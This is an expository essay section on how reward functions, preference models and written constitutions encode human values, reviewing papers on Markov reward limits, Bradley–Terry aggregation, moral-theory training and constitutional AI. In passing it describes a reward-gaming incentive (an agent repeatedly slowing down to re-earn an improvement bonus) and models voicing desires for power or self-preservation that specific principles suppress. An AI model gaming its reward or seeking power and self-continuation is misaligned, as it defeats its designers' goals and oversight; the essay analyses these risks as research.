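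*Continuity* requires that whenever B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out absolute priorities. Let A be a modest benefit with a promise kept, B no benefit with the promise kept, and C a large benefit with the promise broken. Someone who always puts promises first ranks A above B and B above C. Any gamble between A and C carries some chance of a broken promise, so this person thinks it is worse than B, however small the chance. Getting A for certain is better than B, so no probability of C makes the gamble exactly as good as B. A reward can approximate this ranking with a penalty of 1,000 for a broken promise, but then a one-in-a-million risk of breaking one is worth taking for any benefit above 0.001. This may be an advantage of the reward, since any promise might be broken and a person who refused every such risk could hardly make one.

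The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is new in Bowling and colleagues' paper. They state it as indifference between two lotteries, but it is easier to read in terms of utilities:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Placing the same event before two futures can shrink the difference in their values but never reverse it. A person might reasonably prefer a concert to dinner with a friend if they have promised nothing, but prefer the dinner if they have promised to come. Let $t$ be the promise. If the concert is better by 2 without the promise, it is better by $2\gamma(t)$ after it, which is never negative, so the dinner can't become the better option. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier proposed a similar axiom, memorylessness, which requires only that the order of the two futures stay the same, and the dinner example violates that too.

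The usual fix is to include more information in each observation. If observations record whether a promise is outstanding, going to a concert while a friend waits is a different event from going with no promise outstanding, and it can have its own reward. Without the fifth axiom, the other four still guarantee a kind of reward, defined as the change in utility that each new transition brings. But this reward depends on the whole history, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past. A reward model that reads an entire conversation before scoring the reply has a complete memory of that conversation. For assistants, then, the first four axioms are probably the more serious restriction, except where values depend on what happened in other conversations.

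Psychologists have found many ways people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is separate from whether the goal is coherent. This seems right when the violations are mistakes, but the doctor who tosses a coin is not obviously making a mistake.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

The earlier paper *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) contains simple tasks that violate the fifth axiom. In one, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. In another, the agent passes through two states and must choose a different action in each.

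The two-state task is a familiar kind of fairness. Suppose an assistant hands out one treat on Monday and one on Tuesday, and should give them to different children. The reward depends only on the day and on who gets the treat. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the rewards for giving Monday's treat to Ana or to Ben, and $t_A$ and $t_B$ Tuesday's rewards after any discount. Then

$$(m_A + t_B) + (m_B + t_A) = (m_A + t_A) + (m_B + t_B).$$

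The left side adds up the values of the two fair schemes, and the right side adds up the values of the two unfair ones. If both fair schemes have the highest possible value $V$, the unfair schemes must also add up to $2V$. Neither can exceed $V$, so each equals $V$, and giving both treats to Ana has the same value as sharing them. Requiring only that each fair scheme beat each unfair one also fails, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

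*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that, for any Markov reward, the best policies are exactly those that keep to a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. The reward can permit Ana or Ben on both days, but Tuesday's list can't depend on what happened on Monday unless the state records it. A Markov reward also can't make it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because if mixing the three is best, so is always playing rock.

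Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became more varied. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. A more useful result for designers is their efficient algorithm, which constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, then searches for rewards that make these policies equally good and better than any other policy that differs from one of them in a single action.

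*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), by two members of the same team, borrows a distinction from linguistics, treating a reward function as syntax and the preference it induces over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. Small changes in syntax can also have large effects on meaning. If a runner preparing for a marathon adds a reward for beating the previous day's time, the best plan is to repeatedly slow down and improve again. A matching penalty for getting slower removes that incentive and leaves the original goal intact.

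Abel and Ho widen the question from what a Markov reward can express to which language a designer should choose for a goal, though they prove no new theorem. They list several languages that can express preferences a Markov reward can't, including ranked goals, goals with constraints and goals of doing well enough. The choice also depends on computation, because Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, the standard way to compute a good policy step by step, and some of the richer languages are harder to compute with. Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 paper's result when they describe it as showing that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward captures. The 2021 paper proves this only for some environments, and the broader claim is false for an environment with a single state, where a reward can single out any set of actions.

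### Rewarding one policy directly

A defender of rewards could reply that this matters little, because a designer can always reward one good policy. If the policy chooses a definite action in each state, the designer can make it optimal by giving that action a reward of 0 and every other action −1. This works for "Ana on Monday, Ben on Tuesday", and a parent may not mind which of the two fair schemes the assistant follows.

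The construction is correct, but the designer must already know the right action in every state. Bowling and colleagues object that an agent with such a goal has little left to work out, because the goal is the policy in another form.

The reward also treats all departures from the policy alike. In Abel and colleagues' example, an agent on a grid should reach a goal square and avoid a fire. If the designer specifies only the best route, the task doesn't distinguish walking into the fire from standing still. With the 0 and −1 rewards, breaking a promise and phrasing a sentence badly get the same penalty. This matters because, in practice, a system can almost never follow the best policy exactly.

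Most importantly for generalisation, the reward records what someone did but not why. The same rewards fit someone who keeps promises for their own sake and someone who keeps them only when it benefits them, and those rewards don't cover new cases in which the two would act differently. A reward can also fail to generalise when the states stay the same but the effects of actions change. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments, while no single reward works in all of them.

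In Abel and colleagues' setting, rewards also cannot make one policy better than another if the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues fault the demand for such a ranking, since the two policies produce identical histories. That view is sensible for tasks but less reassuring for values, because people care what a system would do in circumstances that training never produced.

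### From comparisons to scores

The logistic formula for fitting a reward model to people's comparisons is called the *Bradley–Terry model*. Applied to whole answers with scores $u$, it predicts that a rater will prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(u(a) - u(b))$, which means odds of $e^{u(a) - u(b)}$ to one. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives one half, and a gap of about 0.69 gives two thirds. Because gaps add, odds multiply, so the predicted preferences are always transitive. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, the model has to predict that A beats C by four to one.

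Groups of people needn't comply. Suppose three equally large groups of raters each have a perfectly consistent ranking.

| Comparison | Group 1 (A, B, C) | Group 2 (B, C, A) | Group 3 (C, A, B) | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | yes | no | yes | 2/3 |
| B over C | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| C over A | no | yes | yes | 2/3 |

The majority preferences form a cycle, the paradox of voting that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. To find the scores, assume that raters compare each pair equally often. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives one condition for each answer $a$:

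$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(u(a) - u(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a, b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the actual share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. In words, an answer's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. Answer A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, for a total of 1, and the same is true of B and C. Equal scores predict 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for each answer, so they satisfy every condition. The loss is convex, so no other gaps between the scores fit better.

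A tie is reasonable because the groups are the same size and their rankings are symmetrical. But the scores would be the same if every rater had been indifferent or had tossed a coin, and the preference model predicts an even split on comparisons that actually go two to one. As with any tie in reward, the starting model's existing tendencies then determine the choice, even though all the raters had firm views.

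A slight imbalance in group sizes breaks the tie. If the groups make up 36%, 32% and 32% of raters, A's win rates against the other two options sum to 1.04, B's to 1.00 and C's to 0.96. The fitted scores therefore rank A first and C last, although 64% of raters prefer C to A.

### Borda counts and hidden differences

These totals are an old voting rule in disguise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when something affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They call this *hidden context*. They prove that the fitted scores then rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats an alternative drawn from the whole set:

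$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b).$$

In the balanced cycle, each answer has a count of one half, treating an answer as tied with itself. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value, so real reward models should follow the rule only roughly.

A Borda count depends on which alternatives are in the set, so designers may influence the ranking without noticing. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B to A. With only these two answers, A has the higher score. Then the designers add an answer C, which the first group ranks last and the second group ranks between B and A. A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for a total of 1.4. B now has the higher score, although no rater's preference between A and B has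 changed.

The rule also ignores how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families. They would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave them out. Using invented numbers, suppose the information is worth 10 to a fifth of users and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2, so a reward fitted to numerical ratings would favour including it, but it loses four to one in comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that averaging is always better, because it can let the people with the most extreme preferences determine the result.

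One can prove that comparisons and averages agree when hidden differences affect every answer in the same random way, as ordinary carelessness might, but that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Because combining raters' comparisons works as a voting rule, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

Hidden context can come from the standard raters apply as well as from differences between people. In a dataset that Anthropic released for training assistants, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness, but a reward model's input doesn't include which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A model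 trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so 52.4% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both halves did so 25.1% of the time.

They then replaced the single score with a distribution of scores and trained on the same combined comparisons. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises answers that do badly by either standard, cut the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Because the comparisons stayed the same, this comes close to a strict test of whether the form of a reward model acts as an inductive bias. The distribution did not help on its own, since the rate was 32.1% when the researchers judged answers by its average instead. The experiment tested only reward models, not assistants trained on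 them.

### Preferences without reasons

Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to combine, however well it is done. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call much of the field *preferentist* because it assumes that preferences adequately represent human values. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons for acting. The resulting preference is a *thin* concept, which contains only the idea that one option is better, while helpfulness, honesty and beauty are *thick* concepts, which describe a thing as well as judging it.

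A rater may prefer one answer to another because it is more honest or because it is shorter. The preference is the same either way, but the two reasons favour different answers when the more honest answer is longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that if we don't know someone's reasons, we are unlikely to predict how their preferences extend to new options in ways they would endorse.

One response is to make honesty and helpfulness inputs to the reward, so that the final number combines several thick judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this but consider it incomplete. Helpfulness has to be computed by estimating what the other person is trying to do and whether the action advanced it, rather than read from a simple feature of the text. They accept that language models may approximate many of these concepts. A reward model built on one could therefore take honesty into account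 internally. Its training signal would still be thin, because a comparison shows only which option was preferred, and the model has to get the reasons from somewhere else.

They also admit that rewards have the practical advantage of being compact. A complete list of someone's preferences over possible histories would be enormous, and it would give no guidance about a choice that isn't on it. Any replacement for a reward function would have to be compact too.

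De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, identifies one kind of reason that disappears. Miriam values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. A utility function can assign a number to each outcome, but it can't record the "because". De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome from the difference it makes to others. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, then

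$$V(\text{vaccinated}) = \big[P(\text{flu} \mid \text{not vaccinated}) - P(\text{flu} \mid \text{vaccinated})\big] \times \big[V(\text{no flu}) - V(\text{flu})\big].$$

Suppose the vaccine cuts Miriam's risk of flu from 30% to 10%, and avoiding flu is worth 50 to her. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.2 × 50 = 10. If she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work, its value drops to zero. A system that had stored only the value of 10 would still recommend the vaccine.

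The problem is more with what the designer chooses to reward than with using numbers. A reward for avoiding flu, combined with an accurate model of what vaccines do, gives the right answer in both cases, and de Font-Reaulx himself recommends combining values with models of the world. But the designer has to know which values are basic. If some people keep promises because trust is useful and others because they gave their word, a reward for trust will suit the first group and misrepresent the second. A rater's comparisons seldom show which group the rater belongs to, and inferring values from behaviour has a similar difficulty.

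### Values without a common measure

Some philosophers doubt that even a complete account of people's reasons would lead to a single scale. Isaiah Berlin argued that people have many ultimate values, such as liberty and equality, that these conflict, and that no common measure settles every conflict. Philosophers call values without such a measure *incommensurable*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good.

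If the two options were exactly equal, an extra hundred dollars a year in the second country would make it the better choice. Many people would still be undecided, so they don't regard the options as equal. Scoring each option with a single number can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people do have such gaps in their preferences, so completeness can fail in practice. Forced choices between the options would probably split evenly, and a reward model trained on them would then assign equal scores, just as it does for the cycle and for real indifference.

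We could instead give the reward several components, such as one that scores benefit and another that scores promises. A system could then rank one option above another only if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one, so incomparable options would stay incomparable. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies such rewards for tasks with the same structure as sharing the treats. Bowling and colleagues report its conclusion that these rewards can express strictly more than a single number can. In the treats example, we can count Ana's and Ben's treats separately and accept only schemes in which Ana and Ben each get at least one.

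A list of components does not determine which action a system should choose. If the system weights the components and adds them up, the result is a single number again. Weighting can also exclude compromises. Suppose three options score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two values. Whatever weights (summing to one) the designer picks, one of the lopsided options scores at least 5 and the balanced one scores 4. The system could avoid weights by ranking the components or setting limits on some of them, but ranking violates continuity and limits can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues consider this a drawback of abandoning a single reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are less troubled, because they deny that rational agents must satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

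### Which reward structures match moral categories

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, approach the choice of structure from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other standards have in common. They separate several families of concepts and ask which parts of a reinforcement learning system each could describe. Right and wrong can't describe a reward because, unlike rewards, they don't come in degrees. They fit actions and policies. For example, an action can be right because the best policy includes it. A reward is more like an amount of goodness, or the strength of a reason for or against an action.

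On either reading, a single reward is an odd way to represent morality, since it allows only one respect in which actions can be good and only one kind of reason. Knoks and Slavkovik use the case of someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child on the way. Saving the child is right, but the promise still matters, which is why the person owes the friend an apology. A total that records only how much better it was to save the child leaves out the promise and the apology owed.

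A reward with several components does better because each component can represent a different kind of reason. Knoks and Slavkovik examine one such proposal, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which ranks values in a fixed order and maximises the highest first. They object that the relative importance of moral considerations changes with the situation, which a fixed ranking can't reflect.

Much depends on the rule for combining components. Suppose that breaking the promise in order to go to a concert brings 10 more units of benefit than keeping it, and that breaking it to save the child brings 1,000 more.

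| Rule | Concert | Drowning child |
|---|---|---|
| Add up, with a cost of 50 for a broken promise | keep the promise | break it |
| Promises first, then benefit | keep the promise | keep it |
| Benefit first, then promises | break the promise | break it |
| Reject only what is worse on both | no verdict | no verdict |

The plain sum is the only rule here that gives the answers most people would accept, so the example counts against fixed rankings more than against single numbers. A designer could store the components separately, which preserves the reason for the apology, and add them up only when choosing. But the penalty of 50 is fixed, so a promise extracted by threats would count as much as any other unless the description included the threat.

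Knoks and Slavkovik don't claim that their test is decisive, and they note that philosophers disagree about many of the distinctions behind it. Their analysis is conceptual and provides no evidence that systems trained on several components generalise better. Testing that would require experiments with moral rewards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest making the combining step explicit. They model a human decision in three stages: evaluating the options by each value, weighing the values against one another as the context requires, and then deciding. The middle stage can leave some options unranked where people would not rank them either. They offer this as a description of people, and an AI system built the same way would still need a policy for choosing between unranked options. It could ask someone, which works only when there is time. It could decline to act, but in the drowning child case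 that is the worst option. If it does whatever its starting model made most likely, pretraining determines what it does in the hard cases, as it did for the raters in the cycle.

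## Training on a moral theory or a written constitution

After choosing a specification's features and form, designers must decide its moral content. Some take it from a single ethical theory. *Consequentialism* judges actions by their outcomes, and utilitarianism is the version that adds up everyone's welfare. *Deontology* judges actions by duties and prohibitions that hold whatever the outcome, and *virtue ethics* judges them by the character they express. Companies that train assistants usually write a longer document that draws on several traditions.

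### Which theories get encoded

Researchers who build ethics into reinforcement learning have mostly based it on outcomes or duties. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews papers published before January 2024 and sorts them by the theory that most influenced each design. It lists 11 under consequentialism, 12 under deontology and only four under virtue ethics. The review suggests that outcomes and duties are easier to put into code. A reward function can count casualties or subtract points for a forbidden act, but courage has no obvious formula. If this is right, ease of coding has influenced which values these agents learn.

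The count for consequentialism is partly an artefact of how the reviewers classified papers. Most of the papers didn't state a theory, and the reviewers generally treated a design as consequentialist if it didn't mention rules or norms. Another 13 papers took their values from human experts or users, as many as were counted under either of the main theories.

The review also found that researchers usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, and seldom with one built on a different theory. Different teams rarely used the same test setting. This literature therefore offers little evidence about how the choice of theory affects generalisation. To measure that effect, researchers need to train copies of the same model on different theories and test them all on the same cases.

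### Four constitutions and one small model

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* reports an experiment of this kind. It concerns *projectability*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term, which here means how far the intended behaviour extends from the cases used in training to cases unlike them.

The researchers started with Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, and fine-tuned it to be helpful without safety training. They wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. The consequentialist constitution makes rightness depend only on consequences, while the deontological one forbids acts such as torture regardless of their benefits. The virtue constitution draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and requires truthfulness, proportion and independent judgment. The subordinate constitution adapts Aristotle's account of the natural slave in the *Politics*, so the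 assistant must leave the choice of goals to humans.

A much larger model then criticised and revised answers to harmful requests under each constitution. One request was for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. All four final answers refuse, but for different reasons. The consequentialist answer cites the pain and mistrust that would follow, while the deontological answer cites the co-worker's dignity and rights.

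The researchers prepared 1,000 examples for each model, half ordinary helpful answers and half safety examples. In the *broad* version, the safety examples covered many kinds of harm. One *narrow* version used only requests about harassment, and the other used only requests about illegal acts. The researchers removed harassment examples that touched on chemical or biological weapons and checked that the examples about illegal acts contained no misinformation, so that they could test each narrow model on a kind of harm absent from its training examples.

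This produced 12 models. Each model answered 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, five times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 classified every answer as harmful or safe, and the table shows the share classified as harmful.

| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
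| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

The starting model gave harmful answers 92.1% of the time, and even the least successful training cut that rate by 56 percentage points. The researchers call this *emergent alignment*, by analogy with the way narrow training on insecure code can spread misbehaviour. The rate also fell for types of harm excluded from training. For example, the deontological model trained only on illegal acts gave harmful answers to 15.2% of misinformation requests, down from 90.7%.

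The ranking of the constitutions depends on the training examples. After broad training, the virtue model is the safest, and the consequentialist and deontological models don't differ significantly. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model is the safest, but after training on illegal acts alone it is third again. In that last condition, 24.4% of its answers on misinformation are harmful, compared with 13.3% for the virtue model and 15.2% for the deontological model. The three models had similar rates on misinformation after broad training.

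The researchers conclude that developers should measure projectability separately, because a constitution that does best on familiar cases may not do best on unfamiliar ones. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for some of the reversals is weak. The consequentialist model leads by only 3.5 points after harassment training. The significance test treats five answers to each of 240 requests as 1,200 independent results, although answers to the same request are probably similar. If there were only 240 independent results per model, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Each condition also has only one trained model, so another training run might produce a different order. The subordinate constitution's last place is better supported, since it is last in all three columns by at least six points.

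### Agreement with a theory

Refusals can't show whether a model has learned a particular theory, because all four constitutions recommend much the same refusals. The researchers therefore asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements, with 100 each about utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and 60 about deferring to authority. About half the statements expressed the view they were about, and the rest opposed it. Claude judged whether each answer agreed with the view. The table shows how often each model agreed with the view closest to its own constitution.

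| Constitution and matching view | Before training | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist: utilitarianism | 61% | 82% | 84% | 75% |
| Deontological: deontology | 63% | 63% | 96% | 94% |
| Virtue: virtue ethics | 93% | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Subordinate: deference | 57% | 33% | 68% | 63% |

Broad deontological training did not change agreement with deontology, but it cut agreement with utilitarianism from 61% to 16%. Broad consequentialist training cut agreement with deontology from 63% to 13% and raised agreement with utilitarianism by 21 points. Broad training thus reduced agreement with the rival theory more than it increased agreement with the theory being taught. Training on illegal acts alone had the opposite effect, with the deontological model agreeing with deontology 94% of the time and still agreeing with utilitarianism 60% of the time.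 Whether a constitution reduces agreement with a rival theory seems to depend heavily on which requests developers apply it to.

To summarise these shifts, the researchers calculate a *constitutional voice*. Let $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ be the change in a model's agreement with its own view, in percentage points, and let $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ be the changes for the other three. Then

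$$V = \Delta_{\text{own}} - \frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3}{3}.$$

For the broad consequentialist model, $V = 21 - (-50 - 21 - 13.3)/3 \approx 49$. The broad deontological model has a $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ of zero but scores about 20 because its agreement with the other views fell. The broad subordinate model scores about 17 even though its agreement with deference fell by 23 points. It had mostly learned to hedge. It explicitly disagreed with deference only 5% of the time, but it hardly ever disagreed with the other views either. A positive score therefore doesn't mean a model has adopted its theory, and the raw changes are more informative.

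The virtue model shows almost nothing about virtue training, since the starting model already agreed with virtue ethics 93% of the time.

Claude, the judge, may also have scored answers inconsistently. A narrow consequentialist model accepted a statement about developing virtues such as courage and humility because such qualities lead to good outcomes, and Claude counted this as failing to agree with virtue ethics. But Claude counted it as agreement when a narrow deontological model accepted the same statement because it fits with the moral standing of persons. If such inconsistencies are common, they exaggerate how far consequentialist training moves a model away from virtue ethics.

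The researchers stress that they didn't train the models on anything like the test statements. Refusing to help ruin a co-worker's reputation is a different task from discussing moral theory, but the deontological refusal in that example includes the words "The rightness of our actions does not depend on whether they produce beneficial outcomes". A model trained on hundreds of such refusals may have learned only to repeat the doctrine, and the test measures the views a model professes rather than its choices in hard cases.

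Still, the result is relevant to inductive bias because it suggests that the reasons attached to a refusal can affect what a model later endorses, even when the refusal is the same. A stricter experiment would keep the refusals the same and vary how much moral theory the attached reasons contain.

The researchers explain their results with the *persona selection model*, the hypothesis that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training brings out one of them. If this is right, a moral theory should project well when pretraining has given the model a rich and coherent picture of someone who holds it. The results fit the hypothesis but don't test it directly, because the researchers didn't measure how well the pretrained model represented each theory.

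They also point out a risk for developers who pick the best-performing constitution for each kind of harm, using virtue examples for cybercrime and deontological examples for misinformation. The mixture might do very well on familiar requests, but nobody could say which outlook the model would apply to a request about bullying. Training on ordinary people's judgments may unintentionally create a similar mixture.

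### Rewarding the choices of one theory

A reward can grade answers that the model produces itself, whereas the constitutions supplied finished answers. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) used such a reward with Qwen3-4B, another small model. The dilemmas came from an existing collection and had two options each. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and chose an option in each role. In one dilemma, about a wounded enemy soldier who can't fight now but soon will, it chose to kill the soldier as a utilitarian and refused in the other two roles.

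An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing. Each theory had its own training run, in which the model gained 3 points for choosing the theory's option, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. The model also earned 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the theory, up to 2 points. This bonus is too small to make the other option score higher, but it rewards the model for sounding like a follower of the theory.

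The test prompts didn't mention any theory. For each theory $f$, let $s_f$ be the average probability that the model chooses the theory's option. An and Du turn these numbers into shares that add up to one:

$$\tilde s_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_g e^{s_g/\tau}},$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how much the formula magnifies differences. Before this training, virtue ethics had a share of 0.586 and the other theories 0.207 each. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian share to 0.964 and reduced deontology to 0.014 and virtue ethics to 0.022. Deontological training raised the deontological share to 0.657, with 0.265 left for utilitarianism. Virtue training brought no improvement at any stage.

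The model could have chosen the deontological option far more often than 1.4% of the time, so its score of 0.014 doesn't show that it had almost lost the ability to reason about duties. The ratio of 0.964 to 0.014 implies that $s_{\text{util}} - s_{\text{deont}} = \tau \ln 69$, or about $4.2\tau$. If $\tau$ were 0.1, for example, the model could have chosen the utilitarian option 80% of the time and the deontological option 38% of the time. These can add up to more than 100% because the two theories sometimes recommend the same option.

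Some loss for the other theories was also unavoidable. Every test dilemma has two options and at least one disagreement between theories, so a model that always takes the utilitarian option must reject at least one other theory's choice each time. The experiment shows that the model's default choices changed, but not whether it lost the ability to argue from other theories, because An and Du didn't ask the trained model to argue as a deontologist. A direct test would be to ask for such an argument before and after training and compare the answers.

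Even the change in choices may be smaller than it appears. An and Du report each model's best score during training, which they picked using the same 50 test dilemmas. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined. They attribute the failure of virtue training to the model's initial leaning towards virtue ethics, but a share of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement, so this can't be the whole explanation. Both Mistral and Qwen leaned towards virtue ethics before they were trained on any single theory, though the two studies measured this in different ways.

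In simple games, designers can reward behavior that follows a moral theory without having people label dilemmas. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Their deontological reward penalized defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated. Their utilitarian reward was the two players' combined payoff.

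An example with invented payoffs shows where these rewards diverge. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Against an opponent who keeps cooperating, both moral rewards favour cooperation. Against an opponent who keeps defecting, the utilitarian reward still favours cooperation, because the combined payoff is 4 rather than 2. The deontological penalty doesn't apply against a defector, so both moves earn zero and, as with other ties in reward, the model's earlier tendencies determine its choice. Two agents trained on these different rewards with cooperative partners could therefore behave identically until one of them met a defector.

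Tennant and colleagues found that some moral strategies carried over to other simple games, and that moral rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy. An and Du object that the training was long and that the test games closely resembled the training game. The objection is reasonable, but it also partly applies to their own test, whose 50 dilemmas came from the same collection as the training dilemmas.

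### Raters who depart from the theory

A designer may write down a moral theory and then collect human feedback that conflicts with it. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driver to handle unavoidable collisions. The system receives 40 numbers describing a scene and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The team wrote 200 scenarios and a codebook that gives the right action in each. Under the codebook, the utilitarian driver should take the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, and the Kantian driver should always stay on course. A system that ignores the scene can therefore get a perfect score as the Kantian driver, so Mbrice and colleagues use that driver only to check that the training software works.

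The utilitarian driver got most of its reward from a model fitted to the choices of two raters with no background in ethical theory, who picked the more ethical of two possible courses in each comparison. After training, the driver took the utilitarian action in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the team replaced the raters' feedback with a hand-designed reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice and inaction over swerving to save more people, and that the driver learned this preference faithfully.

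The raters' feedback clearly moved the driver away from the theory, but whether the driver learned a moral preference is much less clear. It sometimes swerved right but never left, although left was correct in half of all scenarios. Neither self-sacrifice nor a reluctance to intervene obviously explains avoiding only one direction. Elsewhere in the paper, the team describes the reward model as overfitting to noise in the comparisons, which seems a better explanation. The trained driver did worse than one that always swerved left, which would have been right about half the time.

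The 90.3% is also a peak, and no number of correct answers out of 40 test scenarios gives that percentage, so the two accuracy figures may not be comparable. Two raters can't tell us what people in general prefer.

This conflict is likely to be common, however. The codebook and the raters' comparisons are both value specifications, and which of them introduced the bias depends on whether the goal is a utilitarian driver or one whose decisions the public would accept. If the goal is public acceptance, human feedback could correct the codebook, provided the reward model learned what the raters meant.

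### General principles, specific rules and judgment

A company writing a constitution often has to decide how detailed to make it. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, using the models of the time. They found that principles aimed at particular faults, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, could prevent those faults. They also tested a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, which the principle doesn't mention. More detailed constitutions still gave better control over specific kinds of harm.

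A general principle such as doing what is "best for humanity" contains almost no instructions, so a model has to get its practical meaning from pretraining. A specific principle states more of that meaning, so it probably leaves less room for the model's earlier associations, at least in the cases its writers foresaw.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are predictable, that violations of them are easy to identify, and that it is harder to manipulate a model into breaking them. But rules can lead to bad results in situations nobody anticipated, so Anthropic relies mainly on the models' judgment, explains its reasons at length, and keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be especially harmful.

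In its constitution, Anthropic argues that a model might learn a much broader lesson from a harmless-looking rule. Anthropic worries that a model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to see itself as the kind of system that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it is plausible because the effects of training on insecure code also spread to other behaviour.

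Anthropic doesn't adopt a moral theory, and it wants Claude to treat ethics as an open subject and remain uncertain between competing positions. Yet its few absolute prohibitions, such as the one against helping to create biological weapons capable of mass casualties, are recognisably deontological in form. They restrict what Claude itself may do but don't require it to stop other people from doing the same thing. The deontological constitution in the Mistral experiment has a similar article, which forbids an agent to violate a moral constraint even to prevent greater violations by others. A strict consequentialist would reject this distinction, so a document that doesn't name a moral theory can still favour some theories over others.

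Prohibitions of this kind have a practical advantage, because a model can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing. Most of a constitution lacks this guarantee. For example, helping a user can conflict with avoiding harm, and the model then has to weigh the two.

### Where the text leaves the answer open

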